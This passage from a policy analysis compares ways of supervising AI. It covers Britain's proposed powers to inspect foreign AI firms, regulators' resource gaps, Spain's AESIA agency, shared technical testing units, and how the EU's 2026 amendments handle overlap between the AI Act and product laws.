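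The government sounded less sure after the summer's incidents. A spokesperson said the government should not assume the existing framework would "always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed adding a clause to a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have these powers over frontier developers, which its AI Security Institute lacks.

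That doesn't mean Britain is moving towards prior approval. Ministers want international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated AI law, and hope to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get it, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory outside testing before release. He worries that extra rules could make it harder to get the best American systems, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). A power to inspect fits that position, since ministers could choose when to use it.

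### What the inquiries found

In 2024 the main UK regulators told MPs that they were "well-placed" to deal with AI in their sectors, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. But in February 2026 the equality, data protection and communications regulators told the human rights committee that a lack of resources was the greatest obstacle. Regulators had an interest in giving both answers, since admitting they can't cope may lose them work to a new agency and asking for money may get them some. The later answer is still more believable, because the regulators also admitted that new legal powers wouldn't be enough without staff to use them.

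In September the committee concluded that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. Its inquiry drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. Testimony like this can establish that there is a gap in regulation, but not how many people it affects. Measuring that would require following a few hundred complaints about AI and counting how many ended up with a regulator that had both the power and the skill to deal with them.

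The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) instead lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, including no legal access to models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a release. Most of these gaps concern frontier developers, so a better medicines or schools regulator couldn't fill them. Workers wrongly flagged by software need something else, such as an authority that must take any complaint that no other body will. One new agency could do both jobs, but a government could also solve either problem without one.

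The main attempt at coordination is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which the law firm Lewis Silkin considers important in shaping Britain's approach (*DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026*, 2026). Its four members cover competition, finance, communications and personal data. The regulators of medicines, vehicles and exams don't belong to it, so it isn't much help in regulating the family's assistant.

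### Spain's dedicated agency

Spain created the EU's first AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU had finished the AI Act. It began work in A Coruña in 2024. In a trial programme, the makers of 12 high-risk systems practised meeting the Act's requirements, and AESIA has published guides based on what they learned.

Even Spain hasn't put one agency in charge of all AI. Under a draft law of March 2025, the Bank of Spain would supervise credit scoring, the judges' governing council would supervise AI in the courts, and the data protection agency would supervise biometric systems and border control. AESIA, the national AI agency, would supervise most of the remaining high-risk uses. This is an advantage over Britain, because a person with a complaint about disciplinary software would know where to send it.

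AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, belongs to the ministry that also promotes the use of AI, so its independence is open to question. Nobody can yet judge whether it supervises better than a group of sector regulators would, because the EU AI Act's high-risk duties haven't taken effect.

### A technical unit for every regulator

A government can also leave decisions with sector regulators and give them one shared team of testers. Britain has most of what it needs for this. By June 2026 its AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and the government reports that Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards as a result. But the institute mainly studies dangers such as hacking, and passes its findings to security bodies. A medicines regulator would want to know, for example, how often a model misses heart attacks in women under 50, and the institute's engineers would need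 doctors' help to design that test.

The business committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model, or any action if the institute and a company disagree about how safe the model is. A shared unit therefore needs a legal right to access models, or the backing of a regulator that has one.

Sector regulators may also fail to use the unit. New York City's consumer department never asked the city's technology office for help with its hiring law. To avoid this, a law could require regulators to consult the unit on any product that uses a general-purpose model, and let the unit start a test without being asked.

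National authorities in the EU can call on a panel of independent scientists, though they may have to pay its fees. The panel is probably most useful to small countries, which don't have enough work for their own laboratory. However, a panel of part-time experts is slower than a permanent team and may be poorly suited to faults that must be assessed within the week.

### When two laws cover one product

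The EU's AI Act is a general law that applies on top of its product laws, so the same product may be assessed twice. A company selling an AI scan reader has to meet both the AI Act and the medical device law. If it handled them separately, it would write two risk assessments, run two quality systems and perhaps pay two assessors. The assessors could also disagree. One might accept a false-alarm rate because the tool finds more tumours, while the other asks for a change to the tool that would make its clinical results out of date.

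The original AI Act already avoided the worst of this duplication by including its requirements in the product's normal assessment. Much of what remained was in the paperwork and in how assessors qualified. The 2026 amendments let an assessor apply once to work under both laws, if the product law allows it. The Commission must also ask for technical standards that help companies comply with both laws and, by August 2027, publish guidance on avoiding duplication.

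A stronger remedy is the Commission's new power to limit some of the AI Act's duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify the products and duties by 2 August 2027, without lowering overall protection. For example, the device law already requires risk management, so the Commission could limit the AI Act's version of that duty for scan readers. Limiting the rules on training data would be harder to justify, because the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, lists bias and unpredictable behaviour among the risks that the AI Act covers to complement product law.

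For machinery, lawmakers went further and moved the AI requirements into the sector law. The European Parliament wanted to do the same for medical technology, but the national governments in the Council preferred to keep both laws. The industry body MedTech Europe reports that the Council prevailed. The campaign group Health Action International had opposed the move in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). It argued that devices would still be labelled "high-risk" but would no longer be subject to any meaningful duties, and that copying the duties into device law wouldn't fix this.

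The amendments partly address that objection for machinery, because the Commission must add equivalent requirements. Its separate proposal for medical devices is weaker because, according to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), the Commission could add requirements later but might not do so.

Moving the AI rules into each product law would also make assessors' work harder, a burden that a company's compliance bill doesn't include. While scanners, lifts and toys share one set of AI requirements, an assessor who learns to check training data for one can use much of that skill on the others. If each law gets its own version, assessors will have to learn them separately, and lawmakers will amend them at different times.
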